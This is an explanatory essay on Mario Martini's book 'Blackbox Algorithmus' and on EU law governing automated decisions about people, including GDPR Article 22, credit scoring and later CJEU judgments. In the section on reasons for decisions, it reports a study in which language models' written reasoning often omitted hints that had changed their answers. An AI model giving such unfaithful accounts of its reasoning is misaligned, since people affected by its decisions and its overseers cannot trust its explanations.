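# Mario Martini's "Blackbox Algorithmus" (2019): arguments, structure and reception

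## What the book is and what dangers it finds in algorithms

Mario Martini's *Blackbox Algorithmus* (2019) is a 400-page German legal monograph about software that makes or prepares decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose job application advances, and which news a person sees. Its subtitle, *Grundfragen einer Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, means "basic questions of regulating artificial intelligence". When the book appeared, Martini held a chair in administrative science and public law at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. He also headed the digitalisation programme at the German Research Institute for Public Administration and sat on the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government on rules for data and algorithms.

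The book grew out of the project "Algorithmenkontrolle im Internet der Dinge" (algorithm control in the internet of things). According to the research institute FÖV Speyer's project page, *Algorithm Control in the Internet of Things*, the project ran from January 2017 to February 2018, and the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection funded it through a consumer protection programme. That funding probably explains why Martini most often wants to protect consumers facing companies, and less often citizens facing authorities. He wrote the book with two collaborators, Michael Kolain and Jan Mysegades.

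Two shorter texts by Martini belong to the same body of work. *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung*, a 2017 article in the law journal *Juristenzeitung*, summarises the project's interim findings and sets out the dangers in a few dense pages. *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, a May 2019 expert opinion for the consumer federation vzbv, draws directly on the article and the book, cites the book by page, and works out at length which software should fall under which duties.

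The monograph has five parts. Part one describes algorithms in digital life (its German heading translates as "the DNA of the digital future"), and part two argues for regulation. In part three, Martini treats algorithms as a risk technology and looks for models in older risk law. Part four arranges the regulatory tools along a timeline that already appears in the 2017 article. Some tools apply before an operator puts software to use, some during use and some after harm has occurred, with self-regulation by industry running alongside. Judging by the page references in the opinion, the tools take up well over a hundred pages, more than any other topic. Part five summarises the conclusions.

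### Algorithms, learning systems and the law in force

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. In the article, Martini narrows the word to computer algorithms, meaning procedures that a programmer can put into code and that let a machine finish a given task in finite time. This definition includes the procedures a pocket calculator runs. Most of his argument is about learning systems, in which no programmer writes the decision rule. The software derives the rule from training data, such as the files and repayment records of past borrowers, and then applies it to new applicants. Some systems keep adjusting the rule while in use.

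Martini wants to regulate the "algorithm-based decision", which is a decision about a person that software either makes alone or prepares for a human. The company or authority that uses the software is the operator.

Two statutes already governed much of this field when Martini wrote the book. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, covers the processing of personal data. An operator needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a contract, and must process the data in a way that the person can follow. People can demand a copy of their data and the correction of errors. Article 22 limits decisions based solely on automated processing, but it doesn't cover software that only prepares a human decision. Before risky processing, the operator must also write an impact assessment, an analysis of the possible harm. The GDPR forbids all processing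 unless a ground permits it, whether for a tennis club's address list or a credit bureau's score. In the opinion, Martini suspects that this basic scheme is too black and white.

The other statute is Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG). It protects people against disadvantage on grounds such as ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability and age, and it applies in work, education, social benefits and mass consumer contracts, including insurance. It applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. The AGG also covers indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage without justification. Martini considers extending the statute because many uses of software fall outside the areas it lists.

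### Opacity

The "black box" of the title, a term Martini credits to the American lawyer Frank Pasquale, has two quite different causes, one of which is technical. In a neural network, a learning system made of many connected nodes, the result depends on countless weighted decisions at the individual nodes. The program code does not contain the pattern the system has learned, so reading the code is little help. Martini writes that even the developers can often say only that the system reached a decision, not why.

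The other cause is legal. Companies keep their code and scoring formulas as trade secrets, and outsiders usually have no right to see them. Open-source software removes this obstacle, but as Martini notes in the opinion, few people can read the code, and operators add their own configurations. The average consumer still needs someone else to check the software.

The two causes of opacity, legal secrecy and technical complexity, call for different remedies. Parliament can lift legal secrecy by statute, at least towards a supervisory authority bound by confidentiality, but it cannot make a neural network intelligible that way. A credit score that comes from a short secret formula is opaque only for legal reasons, and much of the software that annoyed German consumers in 2019 may have been of this kind. Martini tends to describe both causes with the single metaphor of the black box, which makes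 the problem look more uniform than it is.

He worries about both for the same reason, though. People can check whether a decision was lawful only if they know and understand the data, the sequence of steps and the weight of each criterion, so someone who is refused without an explanation has no basis for contesting the refusal.

### Discrimination

Martini argues that calculation is not neutral, and he describes several ways it becomes biased. First, people build the models and choose what the software should optimise. A lender's software is designed to increase the lender's profit, which may not lead to what the community thinks is fair.

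Training data can also lead to discrimination. In the opinion, Martini imagines a learning system that rates employees and finds that the number of hours worked is a good predictor of the rating "excellent". Women work part-time far more often than men, frequently because they care for children or relatives. If the system bases its ratings on hours, it will rate women lower as a group, even if the training data does not record anyone's sex. The system thus turns an existing inequality into a criterion without anyone intending it.

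Martini is most interested in how algorithms draw conclusions about individuals from the groups they belong to. Two people may be equally able to repay a loan, but one lives in Neukölln, a poorer district of Berlin, and the other in better-off Charlottenburg. If borrowers from Neukölln have defaulted more often on average, the software will offer the first person worse terms. Even if the statistic is correct, this treatment can be wrong, since nothing she has done distinguishes her from the borrower in Charlottenburg. The effect can also reinforce itself, because more expensive credit makes it harder for people in the district to get ahead, which then shows up in the next round of data.

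The Neukölln case illustrates the mechanism well but is weaker as evidence, because Martini supports it with a newspaper article rather than lending data. Another example, that a shop can quote owners of Apple computers a higher price for the same product, rests on a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* report whose headline is about the travel site Orbitz steering Mac users to pricier hotels. Showing someone a more expensive hotel first is different from charging more for the same room. It is also far from clear that the Neukölln case is illegal. Place of residence is not a protected ground under the AGG, so the borrower would have to show that the district is a proxy for one, such as ethnic origin, and that the lender has no adequate justification. Bank clerks have long drawn conclusions from addresses, and Martini concedes that algorithms are in many contexts superior to human judgement, which fluctuates.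 Software mostly increases the scale of such inferences and makes them harder to notice.

His most prominent example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Martini writes that in Wisconsin the software rates dark-skinned offenders' risk well above their actual rate of reoffending, and that this gap is twice as large for them as for white offenders. He cites *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, but its figures come from Broward County in Florida and differ from what he describes. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, about 28% of Black defendants and about 48% of white defendants had received a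 low score.

The factor of two concerns false alarms among people who did not reoffend. It does not mean that the scores overstated how often Black defendants as a group reoffended, which is what Martini's sentence amounts to. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score went with roughly the same rate of reoffending in both groups, and that this was the proper test of fairness. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both tests at once. This matters for Martini's project because he wants operators to guarantee results free of discrimination, and whether COMPAS counts as discriminatory depends on which test is used.

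ProPublica's journalists never had the formula and instead compared scores with later arrests. In *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, Krafft and Zweig use software that predicts reoffending as one example of such black-box analysis, in which the public examines a system from outside, and they discuss the method's limits. Outsiders can therefore sometimes find bias in an opaque system, depending on whether they can get enough results to compare.

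### Power over markets and opinion

Martini lists the concentration of power first among the dangers in the article, though he develops it least. A platform with more customers collects more data, predicts more accurately what people want, and so attracts more customers. Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people use it, speed up this cycle. Eventually newcomers may not be able to enter the market at all. Martini observes that anyone who refuses the terms of Google's or Apple's app store is in practice shut out of central parts of the smartphone business.

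Services that select news, such as Google News or Facebook's news feed, have influence over public opinion as well as economic power. Martini's evidence for this is thin. He refers to "rumours" about Facebook's role in the American election campaign and to the suspicion that the company suppressed conservative stories in its list of trending topics. That accusation, from 2016, was about the choices of Facebook's human editors. It shows that a platform has power over what people read, but it provides little evidence about algorithms.

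Unequal knowledge connects this danger to the other two. Companies can infer a person's buying habits from Facebook likes or even typing rhythm, while that person learns almost nothing about how the companies' software works. Martini opens the article's conclusion with this imbalance. He also admits there that fears of misuse have so far been more widespread than actual violations of rights, even though he proposes a dozen new legal instruments.

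### Why consent and vigilance do not help

Data protection law relies heavily on individuals to read privacy notices and then agree or refuse. Martini thinks this cannot work, for several reasons. People cannot defend themselves against technology they do not understand. They also act against their own stated wishes, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. He cites an experiment with some 3,000 students by the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, in which offering students free pizza made them more willing to give away their friends' email addresses. Reading pages of legal text also takes time that users could spend better, and people choose convenience when the benefit of a service is immediate and the risk is remote.

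Martini gives two reasons for the state to intervene even if people sensibly skip the notice because reading it is not worth the effort. First, what one person discloses affects others, so he wants the law to treat data protection more as a collective good. The pizza experiment illustrates this well, since the addresses belonged to the friends. A model that a company trains on willing customers' data will likewise sort people who never agreed to anything. Second, a single user cannot negotiate the terms of a large platform, so he argues that the state should review them.

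In credit scoring and job selection, people often have no real choice, however carefully they read, and the privacy paradox does not address this problem. In the opinion, Martini mentions Austria's plan to have software score unemployed people for support measures, which makes them objects of analysis without or even against their will. The case for regulation seems strongest here, and it does not depend on consumers being careless.

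### Borrowing from older risk law

In part three of the book, Martini considers what kind of law should protect individuals if they cannot protect themselves. He compares algorithms to genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which legislators have already dealt with and which are also useful, hard for laypeople to judge and occasionally dangerous. He argues that a reflexive ban would be wrong for all three.

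Martini's most detailed model is the law on algorithmic trading, in which software buys and sells securities. The notes to the opinion show that he follows it closely. Trading firms must label orders generated by an algorithm, maintain organisational safeguards, document what their systems do, and give the supervisory authority information about them. High-frequency trading, which lawmakers regard as riskier because of its volume, generally requires a permit and fuller records. The rules also cover software that leaves a human only a limited role in processing an order, the kind of case that Article 22 GDPR misses. Martini proposes a counterpart to nearly all of these duties for software used to evaluate people.

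Martini's argument relies heavily on the analogy, which does prove that operators of complex, fast-moving software can cope with labelling, logging and inspection. It is less certain whether the rest transfers. Financial supervisors watch a limited number of professional firms, which differ from an employer who buys a program to sort applications. The supervisors' task, as Martini himself says of the German authority BaFin, is to protect the trading system and not anyone's privacy.

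Martini takes the idea of graded access from the law on medicines. Anyone may sell vitamin pills, some medicines are available only in pharmacies, and the riskiest require a prescription. Makers of homeopathic products need only register them, while other medicines go through an approval procedure. Medical device law already requires approval for some software. He draws on environmental law for continuing duties on operators and for a way to keep rules up to date, in which parliament sets the principle and the government fills in the details by ordinance. The government has done this for waste water in 57 annexes, which cover activities as specific as wool washing.

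Martini sees the comparison with medicines as limited because medicines law sorts products by active substance, whereas the same scoring method can be harmless in a film recommendation and ruinous in a loan application. He makes less of a second limit. Doctors broadly agree on what counts as damage to health, and a trial can measure it, but people looking at the same figures can disagree about whether there has been any discrimination, as the COMPAS dispute shows.

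### Which software should carry which duties

Since each duty costs money and may hold back small firms, Martini wants duties to grow with risk. He devotes much of the opinion to finding a threshold, testing the candidates one after another.

A firm's size is the easiest criterion to measure. The GDPR in principle exempts companies with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a register of their data processing, unless they process data regularly or in ways that put people's rights at risk. But headcount shows only how many people would lose their jobs if the firm closed. Competition law uses turnover, which is no better a guide to risk. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of the scandal over Facebook users' data, threatened the privacy of whole populations without billions in revenue. Martini would use turnover at most to spare small companies.

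The number of people affected looks like a more promising but still imperfect measure of danger. France uses such a measure when it imposes extra duties on platforms with more than five million visitors a month. However, millions of people use a calculator app without any danger to their rights, and just eighty robots that carry chemicals alongside human workers could do serious harm.

He therefore prefers the criterion of sensitivity for fundamental rights, under which the state may demand more of an operator the deeper its application reaches into protected areas of life. Risks to life and health weigh most. Equality, freedom of opinion and the choice of occupation also count, as does the use of specially protected data, such as data on health or religion. He adds a test of whether people can go elsewhere, which he takes from a Federal Constitutional Court decision on football stadium bans.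 The need for regulation falls where many equivalent offers exist. But a person with a bad score from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, may find it hard or impossible to open a bank account, sign a mobile phone contract or rent a flat, even if the bureau has confused her with someone of the same name.

Martini acknowledges that neither criterion is precise enough to apply by itself. An operator cannot look up whether its software "excludes people from central areas of life". He therefore proposes combining them. Risk is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. An authority would assign a value to each factor, reach an overall judgement and compare it with limits set by the legislator. Lists of covered and exempt applications would make this assessment unnecessary for most operators.

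In the resulting system, a state body first sorts typical applications, such as scoring, into classes of high, considerable or low sensitivity, and leaves trivial software alone. Operators in the lowest class might not have to publish an impact assessment, keep logs or give the authority technical access. At the other end, software that could injure people, such as the controls of a care robot, might need approval before it goes on the market. An operator can then move to a lower class by reducing the danger, for instance through anonymous or synthetic data, but has to prove that the measures work. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also ties duties to classes of risk, though it defines those classes differently.

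The multiplication looks more exact than it is, because the severity of an unfair rejection has no unit and the authority must make a value judgement, as Martini acknowledges. The scheme's breadth may be a bigger problem. His list of sectors that deserve stricter treatment has ten entries, including credit scoring, important insurance, job selection, voice assistants, smart homes, personalised education, review sites, self-driving cars and every decision system that the state uses, even if it only assists an official. He designed the scheme to avoid treating all software alike, but if most of these sectors ended up in the top class, much software would still be treated alike. Much would then depend on the second step, and on whether the authority has the staff to check what operators say about their own safeguards.

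## What people should be told about decisions made by software

The duty Martini would impose most widely is to tell people that software is being used to assess them and how it works. The GDPR already contains such a duty, but it covers few cases. Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) require operators to tell people, without being asked, that automated decision-making is taking place, and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the intended effects. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request the same information. All three provisions refer to Article 22 and share its limit to decisions based solely on automated processing.

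In the opinion, Martini takes "solely" to depend on whether a human influences the content of the decision. If a bank employee just signs what the computer has produced, the decision is still automated and the duties apply, but they do not apply if she examines the case herself, even if she then follows the software's recommendation. The duties therefore largely exclude software that only prepares a decision, which Martini considers a serious gap. In the 2017 article, Martini applies the same reasoning to credit scores. A score prepares a decision, so calculating one does not fall under Article 22.

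The consumer federation vzbv, which commissioned the opinion, was worried about the same cases. Its position paper *Algorithmenkontrolle* (2019), dated one day after the opinion, also covers decisions that rest mainly on automated processing. Its example is credit scoring, where the bank employee very often decides only as a formality. Martini reads Article 22 as already covering pure formalities, but a rejected customer can hardly prove that nobody thought about her application. He considers adding the words "predominantly or solely" to the article but is sceptical, because it is a prohibition with exceptions and widening it would affect a lot of acceptable software. He would rather extend the duties to inform.

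### Recital 71 and the missing duty to explain

Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached "after such assessment". Martini disagrees with readers who find a general right to an explanation in these words, because recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and the operative articles do not repeat the phrase. He also reads the phrase narrowly. The recital mentions the explanation immediately after the person's right to express a point of view, and he takes "such assessment" to refer to the operator's consideration of that view. An operator would then owe an explanation only to someone who had already expressed her view.

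The argument about binding force is hard to dispute, but the grammatical argument is weaker because "such assessment" could just as well mean the automated assessment that the recital is about. Martini concludes that the GDPR contains no general duty to explain an individual decision, and that the legislature would have to create one.

### Labels, traffic lights and a testing foundation

Martini wants operators to label every rights-sensitive application and describe its logic in general terms, whether or not a human makes the final decision. The opinion ends with an overview of eleven sample applications, including household robots, Netflix suggestions, job selection and self-driving cars. He calls his ratings of them provisional. Both duties apply to all eleven.

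Martini expects people to ignore a label that is one more paragraph in a privacy notice, so he wants symbols they can grasp at a glance. The GDPR lets operators use standard icons, and he would require them to. He also suggests a traffic light that would show how sensitive an application is, like the energy ratings on appliances or the hygiene ratings of restaurants. In the book he calls for a "data protection traffic light" and a "Stiftung Datentest", a foundation initiated by the state to inform consumers about privacy risks. The name alludes to Stiftung Warentest, the German foundation that tests consumer products.

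Martini's traffic light would mainly measure how sensitive the field of use is, unlike an energy rating, which measures how well a fridge performs and lets the buyer pick a better one. All credit-scoring software would start out red, and a careful lender would look different from a careless one only after an authority had accepted its safeguards. A testing foundation seems more useful, since it could compare providers directly. Neither would help someone whose landlord insists on a SCHUFA report. Labels could also become so common that people stop looking at them, as has happened with cookie banners, and labelling film suggestions makes this more likely.

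### Reasons for individual decisions

Because a label does not explain why someone was rejected, Martini proposes a "digital package leaflet", named after the folded sheet in a box of medicine. In it, the operator would state in simple language which comparison groups and parameters the software used and which principles guided it in that case. The leaflet would also show the personal data used in the decision, so that the person could spot mistakes. Ideally, the software would generate the leaflet automatically. The greater the danger to someone's rights, the more detail the operator would have to give.

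The duty would also cover software that only assists a human, but it would apply to far fewer applications than the labels would. In the opinion's overview, Martini applies it to five of the eleven sample applications: personalised pricing, job selection, police software such as crime prediction, medical applications and care robots. Credit scoring is not among the eleven, even though he uses it as an example throughout the text.

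Requiring private companies to explain their decisions would break with tradition. German authorities must generally give reasons for their decisions, but a private party can normally refuse a contract without saying why. Even the AGG does not strictly require an explanation in areas where discrimination is common. Martini wants to keep this freedom in general, but he argues that software should be treated differently because it makes different mistakes than people do, sometimes surprising ones. It detects correlations, not causes. For example, teenagers eat a lot of chocolate and often have acne, but it doesn't follow that chocolate causes acne. Where such errors can seriously affect someone's rights, he thinks a duty to give reasons is appropriate.

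This argument is a doubtful justification for the exception. A lender wants to know who will default, and a stable correlation is good enough for that. People reason from correlations too. If the real concern is that a refusal can shut someone out of the housing market, it applies equally to a landlord who decides without a computer. A practical argument might work better. An operator can store the inputs and rerun the program with one of them changed, whereas a clerk often can't reconstruct her own motives. At least in this form, reasons are therefore easier to get from software and easier to check.

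The leaflet might also be inaccurate. Martini concedes that getting reasons out of a learning system is technically very demanding, but insists in the article that this need not make it legally impossible. Software has since become very good at writing fluent explanations, but they are not necessarily accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. They picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

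Newer models have since replaced both, and the test used exam questions rather than loan applications. Still, the result counts against letting a program explain its own decisions. Suppose a letter gives an applicant's short employment history as the reason for a refusal, when the deciding factor was her district. She will then contest the wrong point, and may be worse off than if she had been given no reasons. Explanations that come from rerunning the program with changed inputs are safer, because they are based on what the program does.

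Martini would not require operators to reveal trade secrets to the public, or personal data about the people in the comparison group. The second exception matters because a comparison with "similar customers" can identify someone if the group is small.

### Published impact assessments

Martini finds the impact assessment under Article 35 GDPR too narrow. Dangers to a person's wealth, property or physical safety help determine whether the operator has to write an assessment, but the assessment itself only has to cover the protection of personal data. The maker of a care robot could write a complete data protection assessment without examining whether the robot might drop a patient. Martini wants operators of rights-sensitive software to assess all such risks before they put it on the market.

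Martini also wants operators to publish the main contents and results of their assessments on their websites and to update them with each new assessment. A public register could collect the documents, as registers already do for the risk analyses that drug makers submit for approval. Martini considers requiring publication only when the operator must consult the data protection authority, which would spare small firms. He rejects this because he thinks people should also be able to learn about the risks of a service that does not yet lead its market.

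In the 2017 article, Martini justifies publishing impact assessments partly by saying that it lets people decide for themselves whether to accept a service's risks. But he also thinks consumers don't read privacy notices, and impact assessments are longer and harder to read. Journalists, researchers and consumer associations are more likely readers, and in a footnote to the opinion he argues that the law should leave them enough to inspect. The operator would still write the assessment, and has every reason to describe the risks as small. Publication would at least commit the operator to a written account that others could later compare with what happened.

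Germany could do little of this alone. The GDPR lets member states restrict its information duties under certain conditions but not add to them, and Article 35 blocks a general national duty to publish impact assessments. A German statute could only require assessments of other effects in particular sectors, and Martini thinks running two assessments in parallel would waste effort.

### News services

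Martini wants services that select news automatically, such as Google News and Facebook's news feed, to disclose more than other services, at least above a certain size. They would have to give the public insight into how they select and rank stories. They would also have to reveal conflicts of interest, such as business ties that give them a reason to push a competitor's content down the list, and be fined if they did not. He rejects a duty to show a balanced range of opinions, because people use these services to get a selection that suits them.

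The disclosure of conflicts of interest looks like the more valuable part, because an outsider can understand a business tie. A general description of a ranking system ("we consider relevance and your past behaviour") gives readers little information, while a detailed one helps people manipulate the ranking. In 2017 Martini wanted to put these duties into the German states' broadcasting treaty, but by 2019 he thought that they, too, would probably have to come from the EU.

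### Why not publish the source code?

Martini rejects a general duty to publish source code because publication would expose trade secrets and reveal little about learning systems. He would let authorities and courts see the code when there is a well-founded suspicion, if necessary in a confidential (*in camera*) procedure.

The two reasons apply to different software. If a neural network's code reveals little about its decisions, publishing it gives away fewer of the operator's secrets about them, although the learned weights and the training data may be valuable. Publishing a short scoring formula would be very informative but would give away the secret. For such formulas, the operator could instead publish all the criteria and their weights but keep the program code and its internal organisation secret. This goes further than Martini's package leaflet, which only has to convey the basic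 structure of the decision. Competitors would learn something, but they would still lack the data on which the bureau calculates its scores. Martini's case against publishing code does not settle whether people should see the weights.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute go further in another direction, arguing that data protection law covers the data that go into a system but neglects the conclusions that come out. A person can correct a wrong date of birth but has much less control over a label such as "unreliable", which may harm her more and is hard for her to check. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose requiring operators to justify risky inferences by explaining why the data are relevant to the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data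 and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

Martini agrees that the law leaves a gap. On his reading, the right to a copy of one's data does not fully cover results such as "emotionally stable" or "70% likely to be homosexual", and the right to correction does not cover them either. He illustrates the danger with a website that infers from a slow mouse pointer that a customer is dissatisfied, when the customer may be tired or have an old computer.

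Martini nevertheless rejects an enforceable individual right. He argues that the law protects how people present themselves but gives nobody a claim to be seen in a particular way. Value judgements cannot be verified, so courts should not have to rule on them. The right would also interfere with trade secrets and with the operator's freedom to decide whom to deal with. He prefers binding standards for the model, including its statistical validity, and a supervisory authority to check compliance.

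Martini's reply depends partly on whether a score is an opinion. "Untrustworthy" may be one, but "will default with a probability of 12%" is a prediction that someone can test against the repayment records of many borrowers, and the claim that a particular customer is dissatisfied is true or false. His reply therefore works best for opinions, which matter least to Wachter and Mittelstadt's argument. His point about competence is stronger, because an authority can examine thousands of cases and find a flaw that no individual would see in her own. But the authority will not know that a particular customer was tired, or that a gap in a CV was due to an illness. Oversight by authorities and challenges by individuals find different errors, and it is not obvious why the law should have to choose between them.

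### What the Court of Justice decided

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. In the case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued, much as Martini had in 2017, that it only calculated a value and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU rejected this view, according to the National Law Review. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons.

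The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the bureau had produced the score. This is very close to the problem Martini describes. He thought the legislature had to solve it, but the Court solved part of it by reading "decision" broadly.

The referring court in Wiesbaden had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and the Court did not say how much less influence on the decision would still be enough. The judgment could matter well beyond credit, since AI systems often do similar preparatory work, as the Hamburg data protection commissioner noted in a reaction reported in DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. The Court also left Wiesbaden to examine whether German law contains a valid exception for scoring. Martini had already argued in both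 the article and the opinion that the German provision, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, conflicts with EU law.

The second judgment, of February 2025, departs more clearly from Martini's position. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that she is entitled to an explanation that enables her to understand the decision and challenge it. The operator must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment. A complex formula alone is not enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may be. An operator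 can get that kind of explanation by rerunning its program.

Martini did not find a sufficiently clear duty to explain decisions in the right of access, but the Court later found one there, in Article 15(1)(h). Martini and the Court largely agree on secrecy. As the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* sets out, the operator must provide an explanation but not the algorithm, and an *in camera* procedure is available where trade secrets are an obstacle.

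The judgments also bring the law somewhat closer to Wachter and Mittelstadt's position. If a score counts as a decision, the person it concerns can ask how it came about. She can also contest it where the GDPR permits the automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent. But she has to ask for the explanation, whereas Martini's leaflet would come with the decision. Article 22 still does not cover software that only informs a human who makes her own judgment, although the AI Act of 2024 covers some of these cases through a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems.

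Both judgments interpret the 2016 wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it in its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new Article 22 would list the conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make automated lending easier to justify and would not extend the article to software that only prepares a decision. The existing wording stays in force unless the European Parliament and the Council agree on a new one.

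## Testing, supervision, liability and self-regulation

An explanation only helps people who read it and are prepared to challenge the decision. Most of the other tools in Martini's book depend less on the people affected, because an authority, a court or the operator checks what the software does. His example of a staff rating system that rewards long hours, and so disadvantages women, is a good test of these tools because the disadvantage can arise without anyone intending it.

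In this invented example, a company employs 600 men, 90% of them full-time, and 400 women, half of them full-time. Managers used to rate 30% of full-time staff and 5% of part-time staff "excellent", and software trained on those ratings now does the same. Staff rated "excellent" receive a bonus.

| Group (invented figures) | Staff | Rated "excellent" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, full-time | 540 | 162 | 30% |
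| Men, part-time | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Women, full-time | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Women, part-time | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| All men | 600 | 165 | 27.5% |
| All women | 400 | 70 | 17.5% |

Men and women with the same hours do equally well, but women as a group get the bonus much less often.

### Before use: approval, valid criteria and training data

The strictest tool is a state examination of software before it goes into use. In the opinion, Martini thinks this would usually go too far, because it burdens companies with paperwork and can hold back useful products. He would consider it for systems that authorities use to allocate university places, social benefits or subsidies, and for private software that could do grave harm, such as care robots. Software that could significantly affect elections or public debate might need it too. In the 2017 article, Martini calls the check an "Algorithmen-TÜV", after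 the organisations that inspect German cars, and would in principle make it compulsory for all software that authorities use. Examiners would check the code of conventional programs, whether the data are connected correctly, and whether a learning system's training met standardised requirements.

The stricter rule for authorities makes sense, since people applying for social benefits cannot go to a competitor. The staff rating system would probably not need approval, because the most similar example in the opinion's overview of sample applications, software for selecting job applicants, does not need it.

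The company would still have to show that its criteria are statistically relevant. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act already requires a valid statistical method for credit scoring, but does not define what makes a method valid. Martini wants EU law to extend the requirement to profiling in general and to spell it out, including when a label such as "unreliable" is too poorly supported or too intrusive to use. An operator would have to be able to prove that each criterion matters for the decision and that the law permits it. The standard would be stricter where more is at stake, and a good model's results would also include a measure of their uncertainty.

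Hours worked would easily pass the statistical part of this test, because full-timers in the invented company are six times as likely as part-timers to get the top rating. But the correlation only shows that hours predict how managers rated people in the past. If managers mostly noticed the people who were still at their desks in the evening, the software has learned to reproduce that habit very accurately. A validity requirement is effective at excluding baseless inferences, such as conclusions about a customer's mood from a slow mouse pointer. Protection against discrimination depends almost entirely on the second condition, that the law must permit the criterion, and statistics can't determine whether it does.

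Martini also wants to regulate the training data, which he sees as the source of much indirect discrimination. Operators would have to choose and check the data to prevent it. He suggests standardised data sets, or rules that confine certain key data to the context they come from. A standardised data set for staff ratings seems hard to create, since someone would first have to produce ratings that everyone accepts as fair. Deleting a column may not be enough either, because if the company removed the hours from its data, the software could probably reconstruct them from the number of meetings attended or emails sent.

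### During use: continuing duties and control algorithms

A test before use also becomes outdated, because learning systems change with updates and new data, "like a chameleon" in the words of the 2017 article. Martini points out there that a judgment two years after the event may concern software that no longer exists in that form. He therefore wants continuing duties, for which the opinion refers to pollution control law. An operator would have to test the results before use and keep checking afterwards that they comply with the law. The duty would not cover wider social and economic effects, because Martini fears that including them would overload it.

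Operators of rights-sensitive software would generally also need a risk management system to check whether the problems predicted in the impact assessment have occurred and to respond to them, for instance by sending a suspicious decision to a human. In the staff rating system, it could flag every case in which working hours determined the outcome. Above a certain size and sensitivity, a company would have to appoint someone responsible for all this who knows statistics, mathematics and computer science and who might also be personally liable. Companies below the threshold could appoint someone voluntarily in return for lighter supervision.

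Martini models the risk manager on the actuary of an insurance company. The risk manager in the opinion identifies errors, raises them inside the company and presses for a remedy, but German insurance law also requires the actuary to inform the supervisory authority if the board does not act on certain objections. Someone whose salary depends on the employer may not press very hard, so this duty to report outside the company seems worth copying too.

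A control algorithm is software that checks another system's results for irregularities, especially discrimination. According to the 2017 article, it uses essentially the same statistical methods as the system it examines and identifies the most heavily weighted factors. It can also compare the operator's description of the system with what the system does. If the company told its staff that ratings depend on the quality of their work, a control algorithm could show how much the ratings depend on hours.

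With the invented figures, it would first compare the sexes and find a gap of ten percentage points. If ratings had nothing to do with sex, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times in a company of this size. It would then compare men and women with the same hours and find no gap, which points to hours as the cause. To confirm this, it could rerun the ratings without the hours criterion. If 24% of men and 23% of women were then rated "excellent", hours would account for nearly the whole gap.

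This only works if someone chooses the right comparison. A control algorithm that compared only people with the same hours would correctly find that the system treats men and women equally on that measure. The tool also needs data on each person's sex. Employers have this, but they often have no record of religion or ethnic origin, data that the GDPR specially protects. In a company of 50 people, the same percentages could easily be due to chance. Even a clear gap does not prove a breach of the law, because the employer may have a justification.

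In the opinion's overview, Martini applies control algorithms to all eleven sample applications, including household robots. It is not obvious how discrimination by such a robot would appear in the data, so this tool, at least, would benefit from a narrower scope.

### Logs, test access and trade secrets

Nobody can check later what a system did unless it was recorded. The GDPR's register of processing activities contains only basics such as contact details, the purpose and the categories of people affected. Martini wants logs of how a program ran, which parameters it used and, where relevant, what it learned. He concedes that full logging can be extremely expensive for distributed or learning systems, and suggests hardship clauses. For less sensitive software, the opinion adds a milder option that would let operators decide how much to log, but give them the burden of proof in court if the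 logs were missing or inadequate. This seems a sensible compromise, since a company can usually judge better than parliament what a lawsuit would cost it.

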